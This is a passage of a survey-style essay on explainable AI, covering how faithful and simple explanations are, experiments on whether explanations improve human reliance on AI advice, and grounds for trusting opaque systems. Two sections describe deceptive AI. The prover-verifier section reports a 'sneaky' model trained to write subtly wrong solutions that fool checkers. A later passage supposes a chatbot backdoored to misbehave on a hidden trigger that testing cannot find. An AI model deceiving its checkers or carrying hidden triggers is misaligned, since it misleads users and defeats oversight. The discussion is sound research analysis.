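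| Why would it refuse me a smaller loan too? | A smaller loan would not make your accounts any longer |

It is also true that Ana's repayments would be a quarter of her income, but this answers none of her questions.

Each answer implies a prediction about a changed input. If the first answer is right, the network should probably approve Ana once she has two years of accounts. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, call a simplified model a "do it yourself kit" because a trained user can use it to answer such what-if questions without outside help. They are less sure that giving people the whole model is the best way to explain a decision.

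A kit can reproduce every past decision and still give wrong answers, as in the earlier example of income and postcode. *How do I fool you?* (2019) also warns of this danger. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) notes that most models that predict reoffending depend explicitly on age and criminal history but not on race. If race is correlated with these in the records, an explanation based on race could imitate such a model well and still be wrong about how it works.

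Predicting how a network will respond to a change is also different from predicting how the world will respond. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that scientists who train a network on a phenomenon and explain the network cannot conclude from this that the phenomenon works the same way, however accurate the network and however faithful the explanation. Accuracy compares the network's predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the network, so neither tests whether the explanation describes what causes the outcomes.

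The bank's network may refuse applicants with short accounts because such applicants have often failed to repay, but that doesn't mean short accounts cause missed payments. Perhaps new businesses fail more often, and their accounts are short because they are new. Oh and Jin accept that the explanation could suggest a hypothesis worth investigating, provided it fits with other evidence or someone can test it.

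### Concepts that people lack

An explanation needs words, and a network may sort things in ways people have no words for. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) discuss a unit in a language model that OpenAI researchers called the "sentiment neuron". Its activity matched fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give the unit's concept a new name, to remind people that it probably differs from their own concept of sentiment. A reader who relies on the familiar word will make wrong predictions wherever the two concepts differ.

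People can learn some of a machine's concepts. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for new chess concepts in AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught some to four top grandmasters. The choice of pupils mattered, because these players already knew enough chess to learn the new ideas.

Hewitt and colleagues also suggest teaching new words to language models. A model stores each word as a list of numbers, and the researchers add a made-up word with its own list. They then collect examples in which a request uses the new word to ask for a certain kind of answer, such as a single sentence, and is paired with a suitable answer. Training on these examples changes only the new word's list, until using the word in a request produces that kind of answer.

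In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked the small language model Gemma for synonyms of a word they had trained to mean "single-sentence". One of its suggestions was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, even though the synonym had looked like a mistake. The same request cut the median answer of a larger model, Gemini, from 37 sentences to 4.

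The researchers test a model's definition of a new word by replacing the word with the definition. Across seven concepts, the new words moved Gemma's behaviour an average of 92% of the way from its usual answers to the training examples. Gemma's own longer definitions moved it 83% of the way. But this test shows only that a model can use a definition. "Lack" does quite well on the test, but no English speaker would guess that it means "brief". To find out whether a definition helps people, researchers would have to ask readers to sort new cases with it.

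One objection is that people can describe any concept with the words they already have. Hewitt and colleagues concede that this may be possible, but reply that such descriptions can be long and awkward, like having to describe a house every time you mention one. That awkwardness is a good reason to invent words, but the title of their first paper is still too strong, because existing vocabulary can be enough for understanding if a long description in ordinary words is possible.

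Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider a worse possibility, that a network depends on concepts no person could learn, which they call alien concepts. They say that research on explaining networks rests on the conjecture that few or no such concepts matter to how networks behave, and they leave the conjecture for others to prove or refute. If it is false for some network, no explanation of that network can be both fully faithful and usable by people.

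### Short for which reader?

How long an explanation seems depends on what the reader already knows. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) applies this idea to AI-written proofs. In a doctoral thesis in the 1980s, Letovsky built software that searched a program for familiar patterns from a library and replaced each one with its name. The rewritten program did the same thing, and Letovsky hoped people would find it easier to understand because it was shorter and used patterns they knew.

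Letovsky thinks that unreadable proofs may have equivalent versions that people could understand, and that length is one guide to finding them. Shared libraries shorten proofs, since a proof can use the word "group" without spelling out the definition. Removing repetition also shortens them. A 50-line argument that occurs ten times takes up 500 lines, but stating it once and referring to it ten times takes about 60.

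Letovsky does not count definitions in the library toward an explanation's length, but readers who don't know those definitions still have to learn them. The loan rule is short for most people because they know what income and repayments are. A rule that uses an unfamiliar accounting ratio might have fewer words but take far longer to learn.

A shorter explanation also isn't necessarily easier to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand, and the much shorter rewrite of the Riemann proof still did not give mathematicians a readable argument. The test of an explanation's length is therefore whether readers can apply it to new cases without looking at it. They need to hold in mind only the part that answers their question, whereas surveyability requires them to hold a whole proof in mind.

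### When the properties conflict

Simplicity conflicts most often with faithfulness. The one-line loan rule matches 97% of decisions and the two-part rule 99.2%. A rule with a hundred more exceptions might match 99.9%, but hardly anyone could remember it. The trace matches every decision but is unreadable. The best choice depends on the use. A branch manager may need only the two-part rule, while an engineer who wants to change the network needs more detail.

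The other properties cause similar problems. Familiar words are easier to use but may describe the network's concepts badly. Readers want separate parts, but a network may combine many small influences that nobody can separate cleanly, as with the neurons whose effects add up like votes. Stating the error rate for every group makes an explanation longer. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for a system that identifies fake reviews, describes the two extremes as faithful explanations that nobody can use and friendly stories with little connection to what the model did.

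Designers may reasonably make an explanation less faithful to shorten it, as long as they report the errors. If they make it less faithful to persuade people, the trust it produces would be unwarranted, because an explanation chosen for its persuasiveness would convince people just as well if the system got worse. Miller suggests, however, that a less likely explanation that convinces people may sometimes be better if the aim is to get them to act in some positive way.

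### Can a false explanation give understanding?

Every simplified rule is literally false, because the network does something more complicated. Philosophers disagree about whether a false explanation can give real understanding. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) describes three positions: only true explanations can give understanding, false ones can too, or an explanation can give understanding if some, but not all, of its details are false. It finds no consensus on which is right for AI.

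Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, defends simplified explanations because science has not historically required strict truth. Scientists deliberately distort things to make them manageable, which philosophers call idealisation. The ideal gas law, for example, falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, but it predicts the pressure of most gases well under ordinary conditions. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) adds that idealisations can help people discover facts they could not otherwise grasp. *Idealization and Explainable AI* argues that a simple model of a complex one can work in the same way, helping people understand why a system made a particular decision.

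Rudin objects that if explanations of a model are wrong 10% of the time, a person who can't tell whether theirs is one of the wrong ones has no reason to trust it or the model. Rudin wants people to stop calling such approximations explanations and, when the stakes are high, to use models simple enough to understand directly.

This objection is strong when nobody knows where the errors are, but weaker when readers know which cases to exclude. For example, someone who applies the one-line loan rule only to applicants who are not self-employed will be wrong about 0.6% of the time. They still need to check that the rule names the right causes, because an error rate cannot show this.

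*SIDEs* gives an example of a harmful idealisation. In 2021 the Dutch health institute built a model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the institute later removed the assumption. The ideal gas law is also false, but its errors are small in the conditions where people normally use it, whereas the nitrogen model's error distorted the comparison between roads and farms that people wanted to make.

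The same test applies to the one-line loan rule. A manager can use the rule to estimate what share of similar applications the network will approve, because the estimate will be off by at most about three percentage points. But the rule wrongly predicts that the network will approve Ana, and it leaves out the condition she would have to meet to get the loan.

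## Do people judge AI systems better when they are given explanations?

In most experiments, explanations make people follow an AI system's advice more often but do little to help them notice when the advice is wrong. Explanations seem to help most when people can use them to check the answer, as with a route drawn through a maze. Most participants were lay people doing short online tasks, so the results may not apply to experts who study one system for months.

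### Following advice and judging it

A person relies on an AI system when they follow its advice. Researchers usually call reliance appropriate if the person follows right advice and rejects wrong advice. They need to measure the two separately, because anything that makes people follow all advice more often leads them to follow more of the right advice but reject less of the wrong advice.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 240 people in Germany and Austria who had some experience with used cars. Each participant looked at 16 car advertisements, got advice from the language model GPT-5.1, and decided whether each price was reasonable or too high. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right for three quarters of them. Half the participants also read the model's explanations.

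| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Made the right decision overall | 62.4% | 65.4% |

The last row is the average of the other two, weighted by how often the advice was right or wrong. Without explanations, that is 0.75 × 69.9 + 0.25 × 40.0 = 62.4. Overall accuracy rose with explanations because most of the advice was right and people followed more of it. The small drop in rejecting wrong advice could be chance, but nothing suggests that the explanations helped people spot it. If the advice had been right for only a quarter of the cars, overall accuracy at the same rates would have been 47.5% without explanations and 46.9% with them.

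A participant who followed all the advice would have been right about 75% of the time, more often than either group. Yet the usual definition counts reliance on wrong advice as inappropriate, so about a quarter of that participant's reliance would be inappropriate. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, think this definition is wrong. They give the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and defers to a system that is right 99.999% of the time, which is sensible even on the rare occasion when the system is wrong. They would call reliance appropriate if the person follows whichever of the two is more likely to be right, given what the person knows at the time.

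That is a better standard for judging someone's general policy, but researchers still need the case-by-case measure to find out whether an explanation helps people catch errors, which is usually the reason for keeping a person involved. Ideally, the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

### Checking formal statements

People who rely on a formal proof have to judge whether it proves the right statement. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people can do this for specifications in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true at which times. For example, one formula requires a quantity z to stay below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491.

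The 62 participants saw positions from a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team has to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players. Each position came with a specification for blue's plans, and participants had to decide whether every plan that met it would win. Suppose a specification requires blue to reach the flag by move 10 and get home by move 20, but does not require it to avoid red. The specification is invalid because some plans that meet it lose.

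On average, participants got 13.6 of 30 cases right, or 45%. Half of all cases were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid", so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan.

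In a study by Siu and colleagues, participants preferred specifications written in English but did not score significantly better with them than with formulas or decision trees. People who knew more about formal methods tended to score higher, but the 13 participants who knew them well were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that claimed people can interpret formal specifications, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

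Training helps with some of this. Siu and colleagues review an earlier study in which students on a specification course read the symbols of another formal language correctly 89% of the time, but their scores fell on harder questions, to 63% on the hardest kind.

These results raise concerns about proposals to have officials or operators approve an AI system's safety specification, because a habit of approving is most dangerous when the specification permits something harmful. They cast little doubt on the experts who vetted Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis, since those experts knew both the subject and the formal language well.

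### Early experiments with explained predictions

A reader who understands an explanation should be able to predict what the system will do. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found that people can do this and still miss the system's mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 lay people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, but its predicted price for an ordinary apartment was the same in every version.

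People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-fact model. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula, and therefore the cause of the overpricing, corrected the error less than people who could not.

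Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people too much to take in. In the third experiment, participants estimated the prices before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than those who saw it in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a note that the apartment was unusual nearly eliminated the difference between the groups. The formula had probably distracted people from the apartment.

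Other early experiments looked more encouraging. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with help from a classifier that explained its answers. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the classifier alone was right 87% of the time, so people could have improved just by following it more often, without judging its answers any better.

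Bansal and colleagues tested 1,626 online workers on tasks that people and the AI system did about equally well. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Those who had AI help always saw the system's answer and how confident it was, and some also saw an explanation. These are the results for beer reviews:

| Who decided | Right answers |
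|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI system alone | 84% |
| People who saw the AI's answer and confidence | 89% |
| People who also saw an explanation of that answer | 88% |

People and the AI system did better together than either did alone. But no type of explanation, even one written by a person, significantly improved on showing people the AI's confidence score in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

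On book reviews, however, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues think this may be because most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were easy for people to spot, so participants learned to rely on it less.

### Newer trials and pooled results

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled results from 27 articles on tasks in which people choose between set answers. Across 7,706 participants, adding explanations to AI advice improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. This means the average person given explanations does better than about 54% of those given the advice alone.

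The true benefit may be even smaller. The measured benefit was 0.05 standard deviations in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, which could be due to chance, and 0.28 in those with the highest. No type of explanation was clearly better than the others. Advice with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no advice, so most of that improvement probably comes from the AI's answer.

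Explanations may help more if people find out afterwards whether the AI's advice was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 74 studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, comparing people working with AI against the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. When people got explanations but never learned the right answers, they scored 0.31 standard deviations below that benchmark. When they got both, they scored 0.30 above it, though the range of plausible values includes zero. In studies without explanations, learning the right answers made no clear difference.

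Berger and colleagues conclude that feedback lets people learn when to rely on the system. But only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none compared people with and without it, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Experiments by Bansal and colleagues give another reason for caution. Participants learned the right answer after every question, and with the AI's help they did better than either they or the AI did alone, but they did just as well when the AI gave no explanations.

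Recent trials have had mixed results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), the kind of explanation people were given changed how often they followed an AI system's predictions but made no significant difference to the accuracy of their decisions.

Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, report a clearer benefit. They asked 4,302 online workers to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and found that explanations improved performance. The study is large and its result deserves weight, but higher accuracy alone does not show that the workers got better at rejecting the classifier's mistakes. Lay people who struggle with medical language could improve by following a good classifier more often.

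### Does an explanation have to make checking cheaper?

Fok and Weld propose that an explanation helps someone decide only if it lets them check the AI's answer with less effort than working it out themselves. Suppose an AI system says that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person can either trust the system or solve the maze. If the system draws the route, the person can quickly check whether it crosses a wall. If it does, there may still be another way through, so the check can confirm the system's answer but not refute it.

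Such a check can make even a poor system useful. In another of their examples, a person who is right 80% of the time gets help from a system that is right only 10% of the time. The system's explanations always let the person see whether an answer is right. The person accepts the 10% of answers that are right and works out the rest, for an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

Most explanations of predictions do not let a person check the answer without doing the whole task themselves. A system that classifies film reviews as positive or negative might highlight the words that influenced it most. If a review begins by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible, highlighting the praise makes the wrong answer, "positive", look reasonable. To find the mistake, a person still has to read the whole review.

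Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments according to whether the explanation allowed people to check the answer.

| Could people use the explanation to check the answer? | Tasks | Tasks where people with AI help beat both people alone and AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 |
| No | 24 | 3 |

In the three exceptions, people did as well when they saw the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation. This pattern fits the hypothesis very well, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they sorted the tasks, and whether an explanation allows checking is partly a matter of judgement. Later experiments are therefore a fairer test.

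In the used-car trial, an explanation could point out that a car had high mileage, but this did not settle whether the price was too high. People given explanations followed the advice more often and got no better at spotting mistakes. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result with 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% with an AI prediction. When they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction, they still had to decide what those parts showed, and their accuracy of 88.5% was not significantly better than with the prediction alone.

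Written reasoning is a harder case for the hypothesis, because people could in principle check each step. But *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that seeing a language model's reasoning, or a summary of it, can make people worse at noticing wrong answers. This is compatible with the hypothesis if checking the reasoning takes about as much effort as solving the problem.

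People may also ignore a check that is available. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links each claim in an AI system's answer about research papers to the evidence for it. The 26 participants said they trusted the AI less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but they did not rely on it significantly less. A study this small could have missed a moderate change in reliance.

The hypothesis therefore holds up fairly well, though "only" is probably too strong. If Berger and colleagues are right, people who get feedback can learn which kinds of explanation tend to accompany mistakes, even if they cannot check any single answer. Fok and Weld themselves accept that an explanation sometimes exposes an obvious fault, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. They think this seldom helps, because a system can have a plausible reason for a wrong answer or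 a bad reason for a correct one.

Fok and Weld also argue that an explanation's faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. If a route through a maze is open, it does not matter how the system found it. This is right for that maze, but a valid route gives little reason to trust the system's answer to the next one. Someone who wants to predict the system's behaviour or find its faults still needs a faithful explanation, which is why Fok and Weld limit their argument to single decisions.

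### Training models to write solutions people can check

If checking is what matters, developers could train models to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with language models that solved school maths problems. They first trained a model only to get the right answers. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

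Kirchner and colleagues then trained two models against each other. The "prover" writes solutions, and a much smaller "verifier", in one case a thousandth of the prover's size, scores how likely they are to be right. Each round has two steps:

1. The researchers train the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from provers in earlier rounds.
2. They train the prover to play two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for right solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

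Training on the sneaky solutions makes the next verifier harder to fool. Ideally, it would accept all the helpful prover's solutions, all of them correct, and reject every wrong solution that a similar prover could write. In practice, a trained verifier or a person in a hurry can only come close.

Over several rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and contractors became faster and more accurate at judging its solutions. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as those of the model before this training, and far more of them were right. But it was less accurate than the model trained only to get the right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

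The training also made the model better at deceiving people in its sneaky role. Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might contain a single subtle one, such as an equation that did not match the wording of the problem. Contractors caught fewer of these wrong solutions in later rounds. This finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws, so it is weaker evidence than the results for the helpful prover, but the risk is plausible because the training rewards deception in the sneaky role.

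The method has other limits. It used problems with known answers, but people most need help with problems whose answers they do not know. Training was unstable when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, and when the two were the same size, people found the solutions hard to check. Kirchner and colleagues also acknowledge that a readable solution can show that an answer is right without showing how the network found it.

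*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes splitting the prover's job between two models. A "solver" learns only to get the right answer, so it doesn't have to give up accuracy to be readable, and a "translator" rewrites its solution in a form that the verifier can check. The paper proves that when this prover-verifier game reaches equilibrium, the translator is faithful to the solver and checkable. The proof is about a verifier model, so whether people can also check the translations has to be tested by experiment.

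### How explanations create unwarranted confidence

Long, fluent explanations can create unwarranted trust by making wrong answers as convincing as right ones. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people who read long written explanations tend to believe plausible ones without closely checking their accuracy or logic. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* suggests that people assume a model's answer is right because its reasoning resembles an expert's step-by-step work.

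However, longer explanations are not always more convincing. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study of 100 people in which longer explanations slowed readers down and left them less satisfied. In the 2026 experiment on persuasive explanations, people seemed to follow the AI less often when the explanations were meant to be extremely persuasive, perhaps because they found those explanations unconvincing.

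Information that has no bearing on whether an answer is right can still reassure people. In the used-car trial, some participants saw two separate assessments of each car, one based on its photographs and one on its technical details. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the advice was right equally often whether or not these assessments agreed. People still followed the advice more often when they could see that the assessments agreed, while seeing them disagree did not change how often they followed it. People who saw the separate assessments rejected 35.8% of the wrong advice, compared with 41.9% for those who did not.

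Fok and Weld cite work in which explanations increased people's trust regardless of how good the explanations were. But meaningless explanations may confuse people instead of reassuring them. *A Comprehensive Perspective* mentions a study of 60 people in which such explanations made it harder for participants to tell how well the system performed.

People also overestimate how much an explanation has helped them. In Bansal and colleagues' logic task, 63% of participants who saw one kind of expert-written explanation rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its answer and confidence. The two groups were about equally accurate, so a developer who relied on users' ratings would have wrongly concluded that the explanations improved accuracy.

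### What is known about experts

The trials on apartments, cars, reviews and logic questions all used lay people. Most had no reason to learn how the system worked, and they spent only minutes on the task. Experts might use explanations better because they know more about the subject, but the neurosurgeons gained little from them, and the people who knew formal methods well could not tell when they themselves were wrong.

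Bansal and colleagues cite a study in which explanations led data scientists to trust models too much when deciding whether to deploy them. That task is closer to the work of interpretability researchers, who also judge a whole model instead of one answer at a time.

None of these experiments tested interpretability researchers, who have an advantage over the participants because they can change part of a network and see what happens. They may also be more attached to an explanation, especially if they spent months finding it. To test them, someone could train small networks to follow a known method, then give some researchers the true explanation and others a false one that is just as clear. The researchers would predict how the network responds to new inputs and decide whether to accept the explanation. Counting how often they accept the false ones would give the equivalent of the second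 row in the used-car table.

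## Can a learned system be trusted without being explained?

People can have good grounds for trusting a system that nobody can explain, if it has worked reliably on cases like those it will be used on. This is how most people come to trust a medicine. But this evidence stops applying when the cases change, or when the system behaves differently in tests than in use, and further tests may not reveal either problem. An explanation can help, though researchers who study the inside of networks now promise less than they used to.

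### Reliability as a ground for trust

A computer simulation of the climate takes too many steps for anyone to follow. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) ask how scientists can be justified in believing the results of such simulations. They start from reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine. If the machine is reliable, the next cup will probably be good, and the drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works.

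Goldman's theory does not require people to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek find this too lenient, because it gives scientists no reason to check their simulations, which they do constantly. In their version, a scientist can skip the steps of the calculation but must have reasons to think that it is reliable. They describe four sources of such reasons, which carry over to learned systems with varying success:

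| Source | For a simulation | For a learned system |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | The program solves its equations correctly, and the results match measurements | The answers match known answers, but there are usually no equations to check them against |
| Robustness analysis | Different models give the same result | Separately trained networks agree, though they may share a fault in their training data |
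| History | Similar methods have succeeded or failed before | The same |
| Expert knowledge | Specialists find the results credible | The same |

Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a weak source of evidence that a system is reliable, and verification and validation a strong one. Verification is mostly unavailable for a learned system, so more depends on validation, which compares the system's answers with the world. That comparison must itself be reliable. If doctors supplied the diagnoses that a test counts as correct, for example, their mistakes become errors in the test. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends, since each method depends on the reliability of another.

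Durán has since extended the account from simulations to algorithms in general. With Karin Jongsma, he applied it to medicine in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021), which argues that doctors can have reason to trust the results of reliable AI systems without understanding how the systems work.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium steadies people's moods. They used both drugs because patients got better. Theories about mechanisms have sometimes been a worse guide than patients' results. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they thought removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed this was wrong.

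Some ethicists conclude that careful trials matter more than explanations in medical AI too. They argue that insisting on an explainable system will harm patients if it is less accurate, and they call a general preference for such systems a "lethal prejudice".

The comparison with drugs suits an AI system that has been through a similar trial, in which researchers follow real patients and see who does better. It gives much less support to a system tested only on stored records. Doctors also keep watching for side effects after a drug is approved, because trials are too small to reveal the rare ones.

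Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they cannot, and that designers should take this into account. Suppose doctors alone are right 80% of the time, an opaque system 95% and an interpretable one 92%. If half the doctors follow the opaque system and the rest ignore it, doctors will be right 87.5% of the time overall, compared with 90.8% if nine tenths follow the interpretable one. This is a sound reason to build the interpretable system, but it depends on which system doctors will accept, not on which deserves more trust. The advantage would disappear if good trial results persuaded the reluctant doctors to follow the opaque system.

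*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues more directly that even approximate explanations can make clinicians who work with AI more accurate. The pooled experiments on explained advice suggest the gain is usually small. Blackman, who reviewed the medical debate in 2025, finds the case against opaque systems compelling when they act autonomously, but not for medical AI as a whole.

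### Do people hold machines to a stricter standard?

John Zerilli and co-authors asked in 2019 whether critics demand more transparency from algorithms than from people. Judges explain a sentence by giving reasons, such as the seriousness of the offence, and nobody expects them to describe what their neurons were doing. Research on human decisions suggests that such reasons are often incomplete or mistaken. Zerilli and co-authors think an algorithm should likewise have to justify its decisions with reasons a person could weigh, and that requiring an account of its inner workings is too strict a standard.

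This argument is persuasive against anyone who wants a full account of a network's weights. It does not show that people can trust a machine on the same evidence as a person, because the risks differ even when the average error rate is equal. Suppose each of 1,000 doctors has a 1% chance of being unable to recognise a certain rare disease. About ten of them will miss it, and their patients can get a second opinion. If 1,000 hospitals all use one network with the same 1% chance, there is a 99% chance that none of them will miss the disease and a 1% chance that all of them will, in which case asking another copy won't help. That is a reason to want more evidence about the network than about any one doctor, whether from tests or from an explanation.

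People are also answerable for what they say in a way that software is not. Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that opaque AI does not fit the widely accepted account of scientific knowledge, which relies on networks of trust between scientists. When scientists trust a colleague's result, or accept a theorem on an expert's word, they usually assume that the person could defend it.

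### The ladder of model access

Shen takes a stronger position than Durán and Formanek. He holds that interpretability, the ability to understand how a system works inside, is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while the ability to run the system at will is both. He arranges the kinds of access a person can have to a system as a ladder:

| Level | Access | Questions the person can answer |
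|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not know that the system exists | None |
| 1 | Knows about it and can run it a little | What do its inputs and outputs look like? |
| 2 | Can run it at will | How well does it do on any given task and data? |
| 3 | Can also see how it works inside | What has it learned, and how does it decide? |

The same person may have level 2 access to a translation service and level 0 access to a system that chooses which advertisements they see.

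The argument that level 2 is sufficient rests on Shen's definition of trust as an estimate of how likely the system is to satisfy a stated contract. A contract concerns only what the system does, and anyone who can run the system on any input can measure that, so they don't need level 3 to make the estimate.

Shen uses software to show that level 2 is also necessary. Programmers may trust a very short program after reading it, but they test longer ones, however well they understand the code. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned users about bugs in a program by saying, "I have only proved it correct, not tried it".

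Shen limits the claim of necessity to "many real problems". The limit is needed because people can prove some properties of some networks from their design, without running them, such as that a network gives the same answer whatever the order of its inputs. Shen accepts such proofs as excellent evidence but notes that they often have little to do with what people want to rely on.

The claim of sufficiency has a more serious weakness, which is that people may not have the inputs they need to test. Nobody can test a network on next winter's photographs, for example, because they do not exist yet. Shen acknowledges this and says that people must then infer the system's behaviour from its behaviour on other data. That inference needs some reason to think that the other data are like the new photographs.

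There may also be too many inputs to try. Suppose someone has trained a chatbot to misbehave whenever a message contains a particular sequence of ten words, chosen from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10⁴⁰ such sequences. A person with level 2 access could test any one of them, but wouldn't know which one to test. Shen concedes that level 2 access is sufficient in principle but may take enormous effort in practice. For a hidden trigger like this one, no feasible amount of effort would be enough without a further clue.

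Shen thinks that looking inside a system helps, above all in finding faults. Researchers found that one image classifier recognised chocolate sauce partly by the spoons in the picture. This suggests that it will make mistakes when only the sauce or only a spoon is present, even before anyone has collected pictures of either case. One such finding can be enough to withhold trust. But dozens of findings that a network has learned sensible things would not show that it works well, and Shen would still want it tested.

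### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a system fails at some unknown rate p, and each test is an independent draw from the cases it will meet in use. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, statisticians usually look for the p at which such a record would have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

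Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n.

| Tests passed without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If the true failure rate were above the bound, a run of tests this long would produce at least one failure at least 95% of the time. A single failure in the run raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need about 4.7 million tests in total, with no further failures, to bring the bound back to one in a million.

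A program that runs one test a second can finish 3 million in about five weeks, but a hospital that sees 100 suitable patients a day would need 82 years to see that many. Even a failure rate of one in a million can be too high, since a chatbot that answered a billion messages a day could fail 1,000 times a day within that bound. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says that people do not use AI in many applications, such as high-stakes financial or safety-critical ones, because its opacity keeps them from fully setting limits on its behaviour and a few mistakes could be very harmful.

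The tests must also be independent. Suppose a tester writes 300 questions and has a program reword each of them 10,000 times, making 3 million tests. If the system's success depends on the question and hardly at all on the wording, the tester has effectively run only 300 tests, and the bound is one in 100.

An explanation can sometimes reduce the number of tests, just as the compact proofs skipped inputs that they could show to be alike. If the explanation is that a car's colour does not affect a network's output, a tester need not repeat every test in every colour. But if the explanation is wrong and colour matters in some rare case, the tester will have skipped the tests that would have shown this.

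### When the inputs change

The bound applies to the mix of cases in the test. Suppose a network that detects pedestrians passes tests on 3 million photographs, only 300 of which were taken at night. For that mix, its failure rate is below one in a million. For night photographs alone, 300 successes show only that the rate is below one in 100. If the network is then used in cars that do half their driving at night, it could fail on 0.5% of photographs, which is 5,000 times the original bound.

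Someone who knows that darkness matters can fix this by testing more night photographs. It is harder to know which differences matter. Shen mentions that when early medical systems did well on one hospital's data, people wrongly concluded that the systems would do well at another hospital. The two hospitals' patients and equipment might differ in hundreds of ways, too many to test separately. An explanation can shorten the list of differences to test by showing which features the system uses.

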